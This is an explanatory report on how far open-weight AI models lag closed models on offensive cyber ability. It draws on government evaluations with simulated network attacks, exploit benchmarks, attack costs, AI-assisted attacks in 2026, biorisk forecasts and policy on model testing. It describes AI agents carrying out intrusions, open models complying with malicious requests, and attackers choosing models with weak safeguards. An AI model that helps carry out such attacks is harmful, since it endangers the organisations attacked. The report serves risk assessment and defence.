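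Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its first measurement of the cyber lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert. Each model got five attempts at every task.

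GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test is a simulated company network. The one AISI describes in detail, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber work even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is therefore too short for DeepSeek V4 Pro on long attacks.

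The US government's CAISI examined GLM-5.2 in the same month, and Epoch AI measured its successor in the fall:

| Measurement | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | Cyber evaluations | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
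| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |

Measurements conflict on whether open models are relatively strong or weak at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber skills, but only with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall. Epoch AI found the reverse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag than the four months Epoch AI had measured on its general index.

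Timing may explain part of the difference. AISI and CAISI measured the lag at release, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a figure for late October, by which time closed models had improved sharply. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

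CAISI's scores show the size of those jumps. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 weaknesses in software used by the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open models made the debate over Mythos moot. These scores suggest that the argument came too early, since GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model available at the time.

A stronger model, Kimi K3, soon followed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the test's most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading closed models completed 28.5.

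An average can hide what matters to an attacker. In one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack. No publicly released model had done so before April, so an open model crossed this threshold within about four months. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. At one success in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. That is about as good as a single attempt with a leading closed model. Someone with many possible victims can put up with failures that would ruin an attack on one particular bank. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern on another set of long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to knowledge than to reliability over long operations.

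Repeated attempts also cost less with open models. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' own prices. On the narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28.

Real networks are harder to attack than The Last Ones, a simulated network with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers built in. Ten noisy attempts on a real company would give its security staff ten chances to notice. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open models, so their scores are probably slightly low. AISI also tested only cyber skills, and the lag it measured may not apply to other dangerous abilities.

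### What an attacker can actually get

CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block suspicious requests, to measure what the models could do. Ordinary customers can't turn these safeguards off. An attacker therefore chooses between a newer closed model, which may refuse and whose owner may close the account, and an older open model, which mostly complies. The open model may be more useful to the attacker despite being less capable.

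GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to develop a working attack when no criminal purpose was stated. Safeguards also rarely hindered AISI's testing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

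An open release can add risk even when a closed model with the same ability has been on sale for months. It adds less if criminals can easily get past the closed model's safeguards, or buy access from someone who has.

### Forecasts and the attacks of 2026

Security agencies had taken open models into account. In a forecast of cyber threats up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called it almost certain that most threat groups, apart from highly capable states, would focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source AI.

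Forecasts of the delay were less certain. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at six to 12 months for China, whose developers make most of the best open models. GLM-5.2, released the following month, lagged by four months on two sets of cyber tests and by nearly seven on the simulated network. Epoch AI's October figure is also at the low end of Amodei's range. None of these measurements supports a delay close to a year, though a model that matches Mythos Preview's hacking skills could still take that long. Counted from Mythos Preview's launch, Amodei's range runs from October 2026 to April 2027.

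The warnings became more urgent before evidence of harm appeared. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. On 3 November Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) noted that software companies were finding far more weaknesses but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them.

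Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes incidents in several sectors, ranging from outages to attackers gaining control of systems. The attackers combined harnesses, originally written to test a company's own defenses, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models that somebody else hosts.

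The NCSC doesn't say how many attacks used resold access to closed models and how many used downloaded models, so the role of open models is unclear. Better account checks by the leading companies would help if most attackers used resold access, but would make little difference if most used downloaded models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had listed the same two routes in July, along with hackers' growing comfort with AI.

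Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said older models, whose safeguards were easy to overcome, worked well enough for many of these groups. Johnson's article gives DeepSeek's models as an example. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent broke in after 90 minutes. The article doesn't identify the model used in that attack.

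These attacks are the best evidence so far for Dickson's claim that lagging models can do harm. The attackers didn't need the newest model, because their victims hadn't fixed old weaknesses. Stronger systems existed by then but didn't stop the attacks, though Kokotajlo expects the far more powerful systems in his scenario to stop attacks like these.

Records of misuse are also skewed because they come mostly from companies that host models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* summarizes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts involved in misuse, 67% of which used AI to write malicious software. The law firm notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. If so, a count of published cases would overstate the danger of closed models relative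 to open ones.

### More AI-assisted attacks, or more attacks?

AI-assisted attacks can rise much faster than total attacks. Suppose hackers carry out 1,000 attacks in one month, 100 of them with AI, and 1,050 in a later month, 300 of them with AI. AI-assisted attacks have tripled, but the total has risen by only 5%, because most of the increase in AI-assisted attacks comes from criminals who switched tools.

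The public evidence can't yet separate these two effects. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an early October Epoch AI analysis that found cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5's release. But the analysis came only about a month into the rise the NCSC later described, and victims often discover or report attacks late.

The NCSC's description of the tools also suggests a limited marginal risk per attack. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The changes were in speed, persistence and cost. But those can matter a great deal when *N* is large, because an attacker who can quickly try many targets doesn't need a new technique.

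Even Lambert, who builds open models, has reconsidered their cyber risks. In October 2026, companies disclosed so many serious software weaknesses that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Lambert's best guess was that much of the activity was people hurrying to repair software, as defenders are supposed to do during an adaptation period.

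The next test may come in 2027. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which it had designed with the NCSC to have no deliberate way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three closed models with their cyber safeguards off. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. The network had no security staff, and a setup mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended.

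The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the agency expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because they trail by four to six months. Adding that lag to the date of the test gives April to June. The NCSC's wider range is sensible, since no one can tell from a past lag how long open developers will need to repeat a sudden jump.

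### A forecast of AI and epidemics

Epidemics are much rarer than cyberattacks, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) about human-caused epidemics. An epidemic counted if it killed more than 100,000 people, whether somebody released the germ deliberately or by accident.

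The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when the institute asked the experts to assume that AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory work. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that the capable models stayed proprietary and had safeguards against misuse, and that companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen their orders.

If each figure held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at 0.3% a year, 4% at 0.4%, and 14% at 1.5%.

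Most of the experts expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but the institute and its partners found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The forecasters misjudged the date by years, a bigger error than any plausible error about how long open models lag behind.

The 0.4% estimate depends on who controls the models. Once an open model has the ability, the first protection fails for anyone who downloads it. Screening DNA orders still works, because it doesn't depend on which model the customer used. The risk would therefore presumably fall somewhere between 0.4% and 1.5%. According to SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models of spring 2026 on biology tasks. Those models came out about a year after o3, so an open model has probably met the study's condition already.

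The study was right to state the assumption openly, because a reader who disagrees with it can use the higher figure. But either estimate is hard to test against events, since a year without such an epidemic is very likely under both. The chance is 98.5% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 99.6% if it is 0.4%.

### Missing baselines and better defenses

Many claims about biological misuse don't compare what people can do with a model to what they could do without one, which is necessary to assess marginal risk. Even if a model can answer a question about viruses, the person asking might have found the answer elsewhere or been unable to use it. In a 2024 experiment, RAND had teams plan a biological attack with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were.

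*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence of the time did not support popular fears. It recommended studying the whole chain of events that leads to harm, including materials, skills and laboratories, instead of only what a model knows. Suppose an attack needs five steps, and an attacker has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is

0.2^5 = 0.032%.

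If AI raised the chance of success at one of the five steps from 20% to 100%, the chance of completing all five would rise fivefold, but only to 0.16%. If it raised the chance at every step to 60%, the total would be nearly 8%. Testing only one step can therefore greatly overstate or understate the danger.

These studies looked at much weaker models than today's, so they are better evidence that risk should be measured against a baseline than of how high the risk is now. The epidemic forecast did use a baseline, and its experts expected AI to make a difference.

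Open models also help defenders. A power company can use one to look for weaknesses in its systems without sending details of them to an outside firm or having a supplier's filter wrongly flag the work as an attack. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. An estimate of a release's marginal risk has to include the benefit to defenders, so it can be negative.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because nobody can yet rely on automated defense systems. An attacker can use an unreliable agent on thousands of targets and ignore the failures, but a company that lets one repair its network risks damage from each mistake. Attackers' current harnesses are easy to detect, but later ones may not be.

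Much of defense also has little to do with AI. The NCSC believes ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Horne said Linux developers had fixed more than 1,000 weaknesses in a month, but a fix protects only those who install it. A forecast of harm from open models needs an estimate of how quickly organizations install fixes, much as an economic forecast needs an estimate of how quickly they reorganize.

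### Which models governments test

Policy shares some of the forecasts' focus on leading companies. The White House's August 2026 testing framework covers leading closed models and exempts American open ones.

There is a case for testing closed models more than open ones. Closed models reach new levels of ability first, so testing them gives the earliest warning, and an open model released six months later may have no new abilities. Testing also takes time and money, which a small developer that gives its model away may not have.

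But a test before release matters more for an open model, because its developer can't act on the results after release. The exemption also covers models close to the frontier. For example, Amazon's Ergo matches Claude Fable 5 on a general index, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards that nobody can impose on a downloaded copy of Ergo.

Governments examine Chinese open models, but they have little time. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after anyone could download the model. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot began offering the model. The weights were due four days later, which left defenders little time to act on the findings while the model could still be withdrawn.
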